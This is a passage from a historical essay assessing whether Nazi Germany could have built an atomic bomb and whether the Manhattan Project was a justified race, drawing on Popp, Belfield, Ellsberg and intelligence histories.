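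The figure of 10 to 100 kilograms supports Walker's explanation more than it supports the others. If the Army's officials had roughly the right amount in front of them, they could reasonably judge that Germany could not produce it in time. But they were relying on a number that nobody had justified, in a document stating that the prospects for an explosive could not yet be assessed. Popp and colleagues note that the authorities never asked the scientists to work out how a bomb would function. Heisenberg did much of that work in eight days at Farm Hall, so he could probably have given the Army a useful answer in 1940 if it had asked.

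## Whether Germany could have built a bomb

A better answer from Heisenberg in 1940 would have mattered only if Germany had had the means to act on it. In February 2026, Popp and colleagues concluded that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach, and that it would have had a very small chance of building a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined programme by about mid-1940.

### How Popp and colleagues made their estimate

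The comparison takes its figures for cost, labour and time from two real programmes rather than from an imagined German bomb project. The Manhattan Project shows what a bomb required, and the V-2 indicates how much Germany could devote to a single weapon.

Popp and colleagues also argue that, to change the course of the war, Germany needed several bombs before the Normandy landings of June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest. The Manhattan Project took about three years from its formal start in August 1942 to produce four bombs, after British and American scientists had spent another three years on basic research. Popp and colleagues think a well-funded programme could have done this research much faster, since Frisch and Peierls apparently needed only a few days for their memorandum. German scientists learned in the summer of 1940 that a reactor would produce element 94, which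 left about four years to build the bombs.

Popp and colleagues set the upper limit on labour at the 60,000 prisoners and forced labourers they count in the V-2 programme. They assume that prisoners would also have built the reactors and handled the radioactive waste without proper protection, as Groves feared at the time. The limit is their least convincing assumption. It is close to the number of people who passed through the Mittelbau camps over the whole period, many of whom were not working on rockets. Germany may also have been able to find more workers for a bomb programme than it used for the V-2.

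In other respects the scenario favours Germany. It assumes that there are no major delays and that German scientists work as fast as Allied scientists did. The result is therefore closer to an upper limit on Germany's chances than to a forecast.

### Why a uranium bomb was out of reach

Raising the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to just 3% takes a third of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb. At Oak Ridge, the electromagnetic plant needed more than 12,000 US tons of silver from the Treasury for its magnet coils and 4,800 people to operate its vacuum tanks. At the peak, 20,000 workers were building it, and almost as many were building the gaseous diffusion plant. Because of problems with the membranes, no gas entered the diffusion plant until January 1945. By mid-August, the whole complex had produced about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium, enough for one bomb.

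Oak Ridge cost $1.2 billion, one and a half to two and a half times as much as the V-2, depending on the exchange rate, though Popp and colleagues put it at three times. By any of these estimates, Germany would have had to spend considerably more than it did on the V-2, its largest weapons programme.

Electricity was another obstacle. American power stations produced an average of about 270 billion kilowatt-hours a year between 1943 and 1945, while a post-war British estimate for Germany in 1943 is 85 billion. The 1% of American electricity that Oak Ridge was using by the end of the war would therefore have been about 3% of Germany's supply. Germany might have found that much for a weapon it badly wanted, but its economy was already under strain, and the plants would have needed the power in one place. They would also have been an obvious target, since Oak Ridge's diffusion plant was one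 of the largest buildings in the world and British bombers easily found Peenemünde in 1943.

All this applies to the methods the Americans used. Harteck and Groth's centrifuges might have been cheaper, but Popp and colleagues think the necessary materials would have taken too long to develop. Ord is more optimistic, because small Soviet and American teams got centrifuges to work after the war with fairly minor changes and existing engineering techniques. Their rotors pivoted on a needle in a loose bearing, and magnets held them up and spun them. These centrifuges were about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams failed because they committed too early to one basic design.

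Harteck and Groth had chosen that same American design. They could in principle have found a better one, so it is slightly too strong to say that every kind of uranium bomb was "completely out of reach". But nobody in any country found one during the war, and even with a working machine, Germany would still have had to build a factory.

### Materials for a plutonium bomb

A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power. A 100-megawatt reactor would make 75 grams a day and would need about 80 days to make six kilograms, roughly the amount in the Nagasaki bomb. The used fuel would then have to cool before chemists could extract the plutonium.

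The table applies this rule to the wartime piles, with weights in tonnes. The figures come mainly from Reed, who gives 2.1 tonnes of uranium for the largest Berlin pile. *Why Hitler Did Not Have Atomic Bombs* (Popp, 2021) gives 2.2.

| Pile | Uranium | Moderator | Highest power | Time to make 6 kg of plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diebner's first pile, 1942 | 25 t of oxide | 4 t of paraffin | No chain reaction | – |
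| Largest Berlin plate pile, 1944 | 2.1–2.2 t of metal | 1.5 t of heavy water | No self-sustaining reaction | – |
| Haigerloch, 1945 | 1.5 t of metal | 1.5 t of heavy water | No self-sustaining reaction | – |
| Fermi's pile CP-1, Chicago, 1942 | 5.6 t of metal, 37 t of oxide | 350 t of graphite | 200 watts | Over 100,000 years |
| X-10, Oak Ridge, 1943 | Up to 109 t of metal | 635 t of graphite | 4 megawatts | 5½ years |
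| CP-3, near Chicago, 1944 | 2.5 t of metal | 6.3 t of heavy water | 300 kilowatts | 73 years |
| Each Hanford reactor, from 1944 | About 230 t of metal | Graphite | 250 megawatts | 32 days |

Popp and colleagues write that no German pile contained more than 6.8 tonnes of uranium oxide, overlooking the 25 tonnes that Reed, a co-author, had earlier listed for Diebner's pile. The correction makes little difference, because that pile used paraffin, in which no amount of uranium would have sustained a chain reaction.

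The closest comparison for Germany is CP-3, the first heavy-water reactor. Heavy water slows neutrons in a shorter distance than graphite does, so CP-3 needed less than half as much uranium metal as Fermi's pile, and no oxide. Germany had enough metal for a reactor of that size, but not enough heavy water. A small reactor would also have produced far too little plutonium for a bomb. Better cooling might have allowed more power from the same materials, but a large increase in power would have needed much more uranium.

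The Hanford reactors produced roughly one megawatt per tonne of uranium. At that rate, a 100-megawatt German reactor would have needed about 100 tonnes. Popp and colleagues put Germany's wartime production of uranium metal at 13.7 tonnes, whereas in 2023 Popp and de Klerk gave only five tonnes for the research programme. Germany had enough raw material, since the 370 tonnes of oxide shipped from Belgium contained more than 300 tonnes of uranium, but it would have had to refine it on a much larger scale.

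Heavy water was harder to obtain, though the American record suggests that a government could get it by ordering the plants early. The Manhattan Project's plants in the United States and Canada produced about 30 tonnes by the end of 1945. By Ord's breakdown, they took about 1% of the project's budget, or roughly $20 million (50 million marks at the 1940 exchange rate). That was five times Germany's entire uranium budget but a small fraction of what the V-2 cost.

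### What else Germany would have needed

In 1940 Germany had no cyclotron that could make even a speck of plutonium, while the United States had nine cyclotrons in operation by 1939. American chemists had 0.3 micrograms of plutonium-239 by late March 1941 and showed in May that slow neutrons split it more readily than they split uranium-235. Unless it used the captured cyclotron in Copenhagen, Germany would have had to build a plutonium factory based largely on theory.

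Plutonium metal is hard to shape because it changes its crystal structure several times between room temperature and its melting point, so the Americans had to alloy it with gallium first. It also contains some plutonium-240, which releases stray neutrons and can set the bomb off too early. The Los Alamos physicists dealt with this by implosion, in which explosives all around the plutonium crush it inwards. The detonators had to fire within about a millionth of a second of each other.

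Germany might have had an advantage in designing the explosives for a bomb, because the Army Ordnance Office was very good at shaped charges, explosives that concentrate their force in one direction. But Germany had nothing like Los Alamos, which at its peak employed about 2,500 scientists, engineers and other specialists.

A direct hit on a chemical plant full of used reactor fuel would have contaminated the surrounding region, so Popp and colleagues think Germany would have had to build the plant in rock caverns. This would have added to the cost and the delay.

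### Whether there was enough time

The Americans exploded their first plutonium bomb 31 months after Fermi's pile started. At the same pace, Germany would have needed a self-sustaining pile by about November 1941 to have a bomb by June 1944, or by about May 1942 to have one by the end of 1944. In May 1942 Heisenberg and Döpel had only just measured their first small gain in neutrons.

An earlier start would have helped, but the supply of heavy water left hardly any margin. Park, Zhao and colleagues simulated the Haigerloch pile and found that a pile of that kind needed at least 3,390 litres of heavy water, or about 3.7 tonnes. At its best wartime rate of 180 kilograms a month, the Norwegian plant would have taken 21 months to produce this. If it had reached that rate in July 1940, it would have finished in April 1942. It actually began at about 10 kilograms a month, so Germany could have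 met even the later deadline only by expanding production almost at once or by using another moderator for its first pile. Harteck's dry ice might have served for a demonstration, but it was no use in a reactor that produced heat.

A real German programme would also have run into unexpected problems. When the first Hanford reactor started in September 1944, xenon, a fission product, absorbed so many neutrons that the reactor shut down. The engineers had to add fuel, and the reactor did not reach full power until February 1945. The German physicists would have faced such problems while believing that a reactor would control its own temperature.

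Some Allied physicists thought Germany could move much faster. According to Popp and de Klerk, Eugene Wigner warned that the Germans might build a 100-megawatt reactor and finish six plutonium bombs before the end of 1942. At 80 days per bomb, the reactor would have had to reach full power by early September 1941. The warning was reasonable as a worst case from someone who knew little about the German project, but the timetable was not realistic.

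### Whether American costs are a fair measure

In the Manhattan Project, the Americans paid for several methods at once instead of looking for the cheapest, and, as Ord points out, they were willing to spend heavily to meet a strict timetable. Hanford, the X-10 reactor and Los Alamos together took only about a quarter of the budget. Hanford could also produce enough plutonium for a bomb about every ten days, a far higher rate than Germany would have needed to build "a few".

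Hanford and Los Alamos had cost about $464 million by the end of 1945, or 1.2 to 2 billion marks depending on the exchange rate. The plutonium route would therefore have cost between about 60% and nearly all of the V-2's budget. Smaller plants would have cost less, though putting them underground would have offset some of the saving. This supports the judgement of Popp and colleagues that Germany could possibly have afforded a few plutonium bombs.

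Popp and de Klerk had given a much lower figure in 2023, estimating about $20 million, or 100 million marks, for each of the first bombs. They appear to have divided the cost of the American plants by the number of bombs those plants could make in a year. That gives the average cost per bomb at full production, but a country that wants only one bomb still has to pay for a whole reactor, a chemical works and a laboratory.

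The cheaper route is also much easier to identify in hindsight. Ord thinks that if the Americans had foreseen the trouble with plutonium-240 earlier, they might have abandoned plutonium altogether. Germany could have saved money by choosing only plutonium in 1940, but its whole programme would then have depended on an element that nobody had yet made.

German planners would probably have underestimated the cost as well. In November 1941 Compton's committee, which had the British results and much better physics than the Germans, estimated that the American programme would cost $80 million to $130 million. It eventually cost at least fourteen times as much. One plutonium bomb could have been built for less than the Americans spent, but it would probably still have been a large undertaking.

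### The V-2 as a comparison

Neufeld shows that the V-2 missile already had its specifications in 1936 and urgent priority in September 1939, and that Speer had been supervising construction at Peenemünde since the start of the war. Popp and colleagues, relying on Speer's memoirs, mistakenly claim that the programme began only in mid-1942, after he had lost hope of an atomic bomb.

The mistake makes the V-2 look like a better precedent than it was, though it does not affect the physics or the costs of a bomb. If the programme had begun in June 1942, the missiles hitting London by September 1944 would suggest that Germany could turn a new technology into a weapon in a little over two years. But the missile took more than eight years from specification to use. It was also an easier problem, which Popp and colleagues themselves describe as the gradual improvement of a known technology. The V-2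 is good evidence of how much Germany could spend, but it gives no reason to think Germany could have built a bomb in four years.

The correct dates also mean that the two programmes would have competed from the start. In October 1939 Army Ordnance was planning to use nine thousand construction workers on the missile factory alone. A bomb programme in 1940 would have needed builders and steel when the rocket engineers were already struggling to get both.

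### The summer of 1940

Germany's opportunities nearly all came between April and July 1940. It gained the heavy-water plant when it occupied Norway in April, and the uranium when it invaded Belgium in May. In June an American journal published the discovery that pointed to element 94, and in July the Army confiscated Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris, with its unfinished cyclotron. At that time, Allied bombing had not yet seriously damaged German industry.

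The same victories made a new weapon seem unnecessary. France surrendered in June, and according to Neufeld, the war economy was losing momentum because so many people thought the war was nearly over. In the euphoria, Army Ordnance's leaders hoped to get the missile a higher priority than submarines and aircraft. Their commander-in-chief stopped the attempt because it would have meant asking Hitler to reverse his cut in Peenemünde's steel. Hitler wanted production to shift towards the navy and air force, and by late July he was also building up the Army to attack the Soviet Union.

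Dornberger could not get more steel for a missile he had been developing for years, so physicists with no theory of a bomb would have had little hope. They might have tried the Army first. It had ordered the missile factory in 1938 without consulting Hitler, and a determined head of Army Ordnance could perhaps have begun a bomb programme the same way. But Becker, a trained chemist with close ties to research, was dead by then, and his successor, Leeb, changed nothing after the discovery of element 94.

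By the time the war went badly enough for Germany to need a decisive weapon, it was too late to build one. Popp and colleagues therefore consider everything after 1940 irrelevant to the danger of a German bomb. The cutoff is less certain than they imply, because it depends on how quickly Germany could have done the research and produced heavy water. Still, a programme that began in early 1942 would have had less than three years to produce a bomb, with almost none of the groundwork the Americans had by then.

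### What this means for the three explanations

The feasibility study supports Walker's view that the Army made a reasonable decision in the winter of 1941–42. But it also makes that decision less important, because Germany's best chance had come earlier, in the summer of 1940. Nobody had put a serious plan for a bomb before the leadership at that point, so there was no refusal to explain.

The scientists' errors mattered less than their critics suppose, at least for a uranium bomb. Heisenberg told Speer in 1942 that Germany could not enrich uranium on a large scale, and he was right. A correct figure for the critical mass would not have changed that. Popp and colleagues argue that the greatest obstacle to a programme was the lack of a German equivalent to the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, but such a paper might have wrongly steered Germany towards enrichment. The original dealt only with uranium-235,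 and the British committee that followed it up recommended enrichment and rejected plutonium. The Germans would have needed to understand fast neutrons and also to recognise within months that plutonium was their better chance.

The claim that the physicists kept the bomb from Hitler requires evidence that they held back in 1940. By the time Heisenberg visited Bohr in September 1941 or reported to Speer in June 1942, restraint could have prevented very little. The evidence from 1940 is mixed. Heisenberg and Diebner sent Harteck too little uranium for his dry-ice pile that spring, which delayed the work whatever their reasons. But in a report that summer, von Weizsäcker told the Army that a reactor could produce a new explosive, just when that information would have been most useful.

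## Whether there was a race, and whether it was right to run it

The Americans who pressed for a bomb in 1941 and 1942 could not have known that Germany had already missed its best chance to build one. Some later writers think the race was real and the Americans had to run it, while others think the Americans had no competitor. On a middle view, the two countries were level until mid-1942, and after that only the Americans hurried.

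People who disagree about the race are often answering different questions. One is whether Germany was trying to build a bomb, and another is whether the Americans had good reason to think so. Even if Germany had been trying, it would not follow that the United States should build a bomb too, because an American bomb could deter the Germans from using theirs but could not stop them from making it.

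### The case for a real race

Germany's uranium work was worrying even without secret reports. The German Army had a uranium project five months before American researchers received their first government money. By the summer of 1940 Germany had heavy water from Norway and uranium from Belgium, as well as its own physicists and chemists.

The refugee physicists worried about uranium before they asked anyone for money. According to the Library of Congress' *Einstein’s Fateful Letter* (2020), Szilard, Wigner and Teller first contacted Einstein because they wanted to keep ore from the Belgian Congo out of German hands, and he knew the Queen of Belgium. Germany's capture of uranium in Belgium showed that their concern was sound.

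The rest of the case depends on what Hitler could have done with a bomb. If he had been the only leader with atomic weapons, even for a year, he might have forced Britain out of the war and kept control of Europe. When the stakes are that high, even a small chance of losing the race justifies a large effort, and the Manhattan Project took only a small part of American military spending. Groves and Compton reasoned this way when they assumed that Germany was working at full speed.

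This defence does not depend on the Germans having been racing. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project*, which is otherwise critical of the project, says that building the bomb seemed a good idea in 1941, even though Germany surrendered before the bomb was ready and so it did not achieve its purpose.

### The case that the United States raced against nobody

Daniel Ellsberg, best known for leaking the Pentagon Papers in 1971, worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force. In the late 1950s he believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) he wrote that this belief was "exactly as unfounded in reality" as the earlier fear of a Nazi crash programme. In an interview with The Real News Network, he called the German threat a "plausible assumption" but said there had been almost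 no intelligence to support it.

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, gives the fullest version of the argument. It draws on Ellsberg and on Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Belfield points out that no other country had a serious bomb programme during the war, if "serious" means anything like the American effort. The United States spent more than 400 times as much on its programme as Germany did, which supports his point. There was therefore no German bomb for the American one to deter. Belfield thinks the scientists' campaign mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade.

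Some of the historical details in this argument are questionable. Belfield writes that Hitler decided against a bomb in June 1942. The Army had decided in December 1941 to cut its funding, and in June Speer approved only modest support for reactor research. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that the German effort "essentially stopped" that month, but the physicists kept building piles until April 1945. It would be more accurate to say that Germany never started a bomb programme, which also makes the argument stronger.

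Belfield and Ellsberg both mention a fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Belfield lists it third among Germany's reasons for not pursuing a bomb, after the time it would take and the shortage of labour and materials. Ellsberg gives it more weight. He writes that Speer passed on Heisenberg's doubts to Hitler, who disliked the idea that life on earth might end under his rule, while the Americans considered the same danger and went ahead. The story comes from Speer, whose memoirs are unreliable about the events of June 1942, and the German Army had already lost interest for more ordinary reasons.

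Belfield also writes that Einstein came to see his part in the project as the greatest mistake of his life, but the full remark is more qualified. The Jerusalem Post's *This Week in History* quotes Einstein telling a friend in 1954 that signing the letter to Roosevelt was his "one great mistake", but that "there was some justification" in the danger that the Germans would make atomic bombs. In 1952 he had told a Japanese magazine that he "did not see any other way out", according to National Geographic (2017). His remarks therefore do not fully support either side.

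### What Belfield's readers replied

Several readers replied in the essay's comment thread, and one suspected hindsight bias. This reader argued that a country that is very uncertain about an enemy should weigh the possible outcomes instead of simply being sceptical, and that one possible outcome in 1942 was that a murderous regime would get the bomb first. Belfield agreed that what the scientists did between 1939 and 1942 was defensible; his essay had already described them as arguably right given what they knew. He added that better information would have been valuable in 1942 or 1943, and that the work continued when it did arrive.

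Another reader asked why the essay's subtitle called Einstein's letter a tragedy, since the tragic part was continuing the bomb project after the German danger had passed. The objection is fair, because a decision that was reasonable in 1939 does not become a blunder when other people make a different decision in 1944.

Another objection was that nobody could have argued for delay in the middle of a total war. Belfield replied that delay was the normal choice. Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all looked at the cost, concluded that a bomb would probably come too late to affect the war, and did not build the factories. Even the United States did little until the British pushed it.

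This is Belfield's best reply, though the countries were not in quite the same position. Britain wanted the bomb but could not afford the plants, and the Soviet Union was fighting a German invasion. Only the United States could pay for a bomb without giving up much else, so the others' restraint is weak evidence that the United States should have held back too.

A reader named Stefan objected that two examples of mistaken races cannot show that countries usually overestimate their rivals. Belfield accepted this and said he had meant the essay as a cautionary tale. The objection does not affect what he wrote about Germany.

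### Level until mid-1942

One reader asked Belfield whether the two countries had been in a race until 1942. He answered that they had been to some extent, but that the race was not intense.

The evidence that the German and Allied programmes were roughly equal in mid-1942 comes mainly from their work on reactors, since neither Heisenberg's group nor Fermi's had yet achieved a self-sustaining reaction. Judging by their papers up to that June, the two sides had made similar progress on reactors, but the Allies were clearly ahead on plutonium and the theory of the bomb.

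Even while the two countries were level, they were not racing. From 1939 to 1941, people in both countries warned that the enemy might get the bomb first, but neither government hurried. The United States began to hurry in 1942, just after the German Army had decided not to. The period is best described as two slow research programmes, with some suspicion on each side, followed by a one-sided race from 1942.

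### Whether the fear was reasonable

The Americans mistakenly believed that Germany was racing to build an atomic bomb, but until 1942 the belief was reasonable. Research in American laboratories was making a bomb look easier to build every month, and the Americans had no reason to think the Germans were learning less.

Bush and Conant proposed spending tens of millions of dollars largely because of a German programme they had hardly investigated. Acting on a guess in an emergency is reasonable, but they can be blamed for leaving it untested for another year and a half, when testing it would have cost a tiny fraction of the price of one factory.

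The fear also became less reasonable with time. By December 1942 the project's own leaders thought a German bomb in 1943 highly improbable. Byers (2002) writes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that the fear was abating as the war turned against Germany in 1943. By the end of that year British intelligence had concluded that the German work was probably not serious, and by late 1944 papers captured in France supported that conclusion. It is consistent to think that the United States was right to start the project and that the German threat had stopped being a reason to continue well before the first test.

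### What an American bomb could do about a German one

Those who wanted the bomb as an answer to Germany mostly thought of it as a deterrent. Frisch and Peierls described it that way in March 1940. In July 1945 Szilard recalled the same reasoning in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, which dozens of his Chicago colleagues signed. They had feared an atomic attack on the United States, against which "her only defense might lie in a counterattack by the same means".

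A deterrent of this kind would not have saved London if Germany had built the bomb first, because the Americans could only have retaliated afterwards. The project's leaders saw this problem. Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the Target?*, quotes an August 1943 report by the Military Policy Committee. The committee wrote that if the war went on too long, Germany might have a usable bomb first, and the United States might have to "stand the first punishing blows" before it could destroy the enemy.

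The threat of retaliation might also have failed to deter Hitler, who kept fighting while Allied bombers destroyed German cities and who had little left to lose by 1945.

An American bomb could have prevented a German one only by ending the war first. This was a real possibility, and it gave the United States a reason to build the bomb even if Germany was not working on one. Bush admitted to Roosevelt in a letter of March 1942 that he knew nothing about the German programme, but he also wrote that successful use of the bomb "might be determining in the war effort". But the planners never seem to have worked out how to use it against Germany. When the committee discussed a first target in May 1943, its members generally favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk in the Pacific, partly because the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode.

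The Allies had more direct ways to stop a German bomb. They could deny Germany uranium, attack the heavy-water plant and bomb any factory they found. They did the last two in Norway at a trivial cost compared with Oak Ridge, and the attacks may well have prevented a German reactor. But such measures work only against targets somebody has found. An enrichment plant would have been very hard to hide, but a plutonium factory in a cavern might have escaped notice. So it made sense to want a deterrent as well, at least until the Allies had a good idea of what was in Germany.

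### A worked example

A small calculation helps show how these questions fit together. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates of what anyone believed at the time.

Suppose that a German bomb with no American answer would do 100 units of harm. Let *p* be the chance that Germany gets a bomb during the war, and *a* the chance that an American bomb would then avert the harm, by deterrence or by ending the war first. Let *C* be the cost to the world of getting nuclear weapons earlier than it otherwise would. As a response to Germany, the American project is worth pursuing if

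*p* × *a* × 100 > *C*

| Invented figures | 1942 | Late 1943 | Late 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a German bomb (*p*) | 20% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Chance that an American bomb averts the harm (*a*) | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Expected harm averted | 8 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Cost that stopping would still avoid (*C*) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of a German bomb at which the two sides balance | 10% | 6% | 2.5% |
| Verdict | Build | Stop | Stop |

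The chance *a* rises because the American bomb is closer to completion. *C* falls because stopping achieves less once thousands of people know how to make a bomb and Soviet spies have copied many of the plans. On these figures, the United States was right to start and, as far as Germany was concerned, should have stopped by late 1943. The same person can reach both verdicts with the same values, because the main change is in the evidence about Germany.

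The result for 1942 depends heavily on *a*. If Germany was a year ahead, as Compton warned that June, an American bomb would have come too late to prevent the first German attacks. Lowering *a* to 10% reduces the expected benefit to 2 units, half the cost. Compton's forecast, the most alarming one, was therefore a better argument for finding and bombing German plants than for building an American bomb.

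Someone who imagines Hitler ruling the world might put the harm at 1,000 units instead of 100. The expected benefit in late 1944 then rises to 4 units, twice the cost, even though the chance of a German bomb is only one in 200. If the harm is large enough, no realistic amount of evidence can justify stopping. Groves's insistence on positive proof had much the same effect.

But early nuclear weapons might also lead to a catastrophe. If *C* is also ten times larger, the original conclusions hold again. Anyone who treats the harm of losing as unlimited has to explain why the harm of a later nuclear war is not also unlimited.

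The example can also be used to estimate the value of intelligence. In 1942 the project has an expected net value of 8 − 4 = 4 units. If the Americans could have learned for certain whether Germany would get a bomb, they would have built their own only if the answer was yes. The chance of that was 20%, so their expected gain would have been 0.2 × (40 − 4) = 7.2 units. Perfect information would therefore have been worth 7.2 − 4 = 3.2 units, almost as much as the project itself. No spy could have provided certainty, since German plans might have changed later, but even a rough answer would have been very valuable.

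The calculation counts Germany as the only reason to build the bomb. A leader who also valued the bomb for defeating Japan, or for influence after the war, would have had to add those benefits. With them included, the calculation might have favoured continuing in 1944.

### How much later the bomb would have come

How much harm the race did depends on how long the world would otherwise have waited for the atomic bomb. Walker thinks that without the threat of a German bomb there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race straight afterwards. Belfield's estimate of "perhaps a decade" is the boldest, and he presents it as plausible rather than calculated.

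Einstein's letter probably made little difference. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, notes that Roosevelt had heard about fission before the letter reached him, and that the committee it led to achieved little. Wellerstein thinks the United States would have been unlikely to have a bomb by the summer of 1945 without the later push from Britain.

Removing the fear of Germany changes much more, because that fear also motivated the British. Without it, Frisch and Peierls might still have calculated a critical mass out of curiosity, but they would have had less reason to send the result to a government at war.

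War with Japan could not easily have replaced the German threat as a reason to build the bomb. Neffe, in *Albert Einstein and the Atomic Bomb*, dates the key decision to 6 December 1941, the day before Pearl Harbor, and Roosevelt had met Bush two months before that. Slow Boring adds that American strategy put Europe first, so a costly project of no use against Germany would probably not have been approved.

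That goes a little too far, because a bomb could have been useful against Germany even if the Germans had none. Conant thought a dozen might decide the war. Without a German rival, American officials would have weighed a weapon due in 1945 at the earliest against tanks and aircraft they needed at once. The German Army faced the same choice and kept its project small. The Americans were rich enough to choose differently, but they would probably have gone more slowly and backed fewer methods.

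No other country was about to build a bomb. Britain lacked the money during the war and tested its first bomb in 1952, using what its scientists had learned at Los Alamos. Ord puts the Japanese effort at about 100 researchers. The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939 but cut it back when Germany invaded, and in 1943 only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff worked on it. Soviet physicists learned about plutonium from spies in the United States, and their government expanded the work enormously only after Hiroshima had proved that a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and would have taken considerably longer without an American project to copy.

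Still, a full decade looks like the upper end of the range. A delay of five to eight years seems more likely, though nobody can test such a guess. The basic physics was in print by 1939, and reactor research did not need a war to justify it. Compton's committee had put the cost of a usable chain reaction at about two million dollars, which a peacetime government or even private donors might have provided. A working reactor would have made plutonium even if nobody wanted a bomb. By about 1947, rivalry with the Soviet Union would have given the United States a new reason to hurry. The Manhattan Project had needed three years of heavy spending, so a slower programme starting then might have produced a bomb in the early 1950s.

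Even a few years' delay could have mattered, though not necessarily for the better. Belfield suggests that if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953, the prospects for international control might have been much better. With a five-year delay, it would have arrived in 1950, when Stalin was still in power and the Cold War was at its most dangerous. One of Belfield's readers raised the possibility that the Soviet Union would have built the bomb first. This is unlikely, given how much it relied on American secrets, but the two hostile powers could have raced in secret from an equal start.

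The comparison should also include the end of the war in the Pacific. Another reader argued that without the bomb an invasion would have destroyed Japan, and a third replied that historians still dispute whether the bomb caused the surrender. If it did, many more people would have died in 1945 and 1946 had the bomb been delayed. But a delay would have spared Hiroshima and Nagasaki, with little other loss of life, if the Soviet declaration of war or the naval blockade would have been enough to make Japan surrender.

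## What each side knew of the other, and why the American work went on

Fear of Germany was a much better reason to start the American project in 1942 than to continue it in 1944. How much better depends on when the Allies could have known how little the Germans were doing. Some of the best evidence was in German physics journals, which reached Britain and the United States through neutral countries during the war.

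### What the German journals showed

Popp and colleagues count about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays published in German journals during the war, including papers by Heisenberg, Hahn, Bothe and Harteck. Germany could hardly have built a bomb without at least some of these men, and they evidently had time for other research.

The British began watching German scientists early. According to Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence, *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013), the MAUD committee listed the German scientists who would matter most to a bomb project. The British then read German periodicals and checked which university courses these scientists were teaching.

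In late 1941 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who worked with Peierls and later turned out to be a Soviet spy, examined a new paper by the physicist Fritz Houtermans on the energy needed to separate isotopes. Houtermans mentioned possible future technical uses, but Fuchs saw no attempt to apply the calculation to a large plant. He warned that the paper might be a "blind", published to mislead, though he largely dismissed it. In August 1942 Fuchs and Peierls surveyed about six months of German papers and found only minor points relevant to the British bomb project. Peierls later recalled that Germany seemed to have "no crash program" and that his findings had been "reassuring".

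They wrote this survey two months after Compton had warned that German atomic bombs might fall in 1943. The survey was good evidence, but Houtermans's case shows its limits. In August 1941, working in von Ardenne's private laboratory, Houtermans had outlined a reactor for making plutonium. Fuchs could not have learned of this interest in plutonium from Houtermans's published paper.

American scientists read journals in which German physicists were publishing on atomic physics and isotope separation, subjects that American censors had barred from publication. Houghton writes that the Americans suspected a trick, because they could think of no other reason for the German government to allow it.

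Oppenheimer considered this possibility as late as 4 March 1944, in a letter to Groves's intelligence chief, Robert Furman. Two of Heisenberg's colleagues had just published a paper on how often uranium nuclei split by themselves, unchanged from a secret report they had written in January 1942. Oppenheimer thought it might reflect "a deliberate or a feigned or an enforced ignorance" of a point that was decisive for the American programme. Taken at face value, the paper suggested that the Germans were far behind.

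Fuchs and Oppenheimer were right that a government could plant a single paper. Faking several hundred would have been much harder, because the country's leading physicists would have had to spend the war writing them. But Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never studied the German literature as a whole.

### The first American searches

Bush had done nothing to investigate the German project by March 1942, but he tried that summer. He worked out what a factory for bomb material would need, such as cooling water and a lot of electricity, and hoped to find German sites that matched. In September he admitted that the method "does not seem to get anywhere". Germany had plenty of power, and a factory could have drawn on the existing grid without a new power station nearby.

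Refugee physicists also passed on news from friends in Europe, often at third or fourth hand. Szilard believed that the Germans might already have a chain reaction because a friend in Switzerland had been told so by the son of a German physicist, who had heard it from his father. That autumn the physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf heard that Heisenberg would be lecturing in Zurich. They considered sending someone to talk to him, but realised that the questions would give away the American project. They then proposed kidnapping him, with Weisskopf taking part. The military authorities refused, and Weisskopf later called the idea "harebrained".

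Secrecy also hampered the professional spies. Few knew enough physics to recognise useful information, and telling them what to look for would have increased the risk of a leak. In December 1942 Bush reported that "almost no real information is available". The Americans did try to test their fears before late 1943, but the attempt was poor.

Intelligence about German rockets made the Americans more anxious about a German bomb. The Allies learned a good deal about the V-1 and V-2 because people on the ground could see the test flights. The Americans heard so much about rockets and so little about uranium that they supposed the Germans were guarding the uranium work more closely.

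In September 1943 General Marshall asked Groves to take over all foreign intelligence on atomic matters. Oppenheimer advised Furman to trace the leading German scientists and to watch German purchases of graphite, beryllium and heavy water as well as uranium. He also suggested testing rivers for radioactivity downstream of any suspicious factory. Major Horace Calvert, whom Groves sent to London in January 1944, compiled lists of German laboratories, metal refineries and pump manufacturers, and checked them one by one. His team used aerial photographs to measure the heaps of ore outside the uranium mine at Joachimsthal and estimate the mine's output.

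### The British verdict and Groves's reply

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was not serious. The British could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, which would have been odd if he were running a secret weapons programme, and they saw no sign of the industrial plants that a bomb would need. One of their sources was Paul Rosbaud, the Berlin editor who later talked to the Alsos mission. The British passed their conclusion to the Americans.

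Some writers think the British knew much earlier. Arnold Kramish claimed in a 1986 book that Rosbaud had reported the German decision to give up on a bomb. Lustig, in *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, calls the evidence for this thin and notes that the British secret service has refused even to confirm that it has a file on Rosbaud. Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, goes further and claims that Britain knew from mid-1942 and let the Americans carry on without telling them. The survey by Fuchs and Peierls does show that some British experts were calm that summer. But the British sent commandos against the Norwegian heavy-water plant in November 1942 and again in February 1943, which suggests that they still saw some danger. Without Rosbaud's file, the end of 1943 is the safer date for when the British knew.

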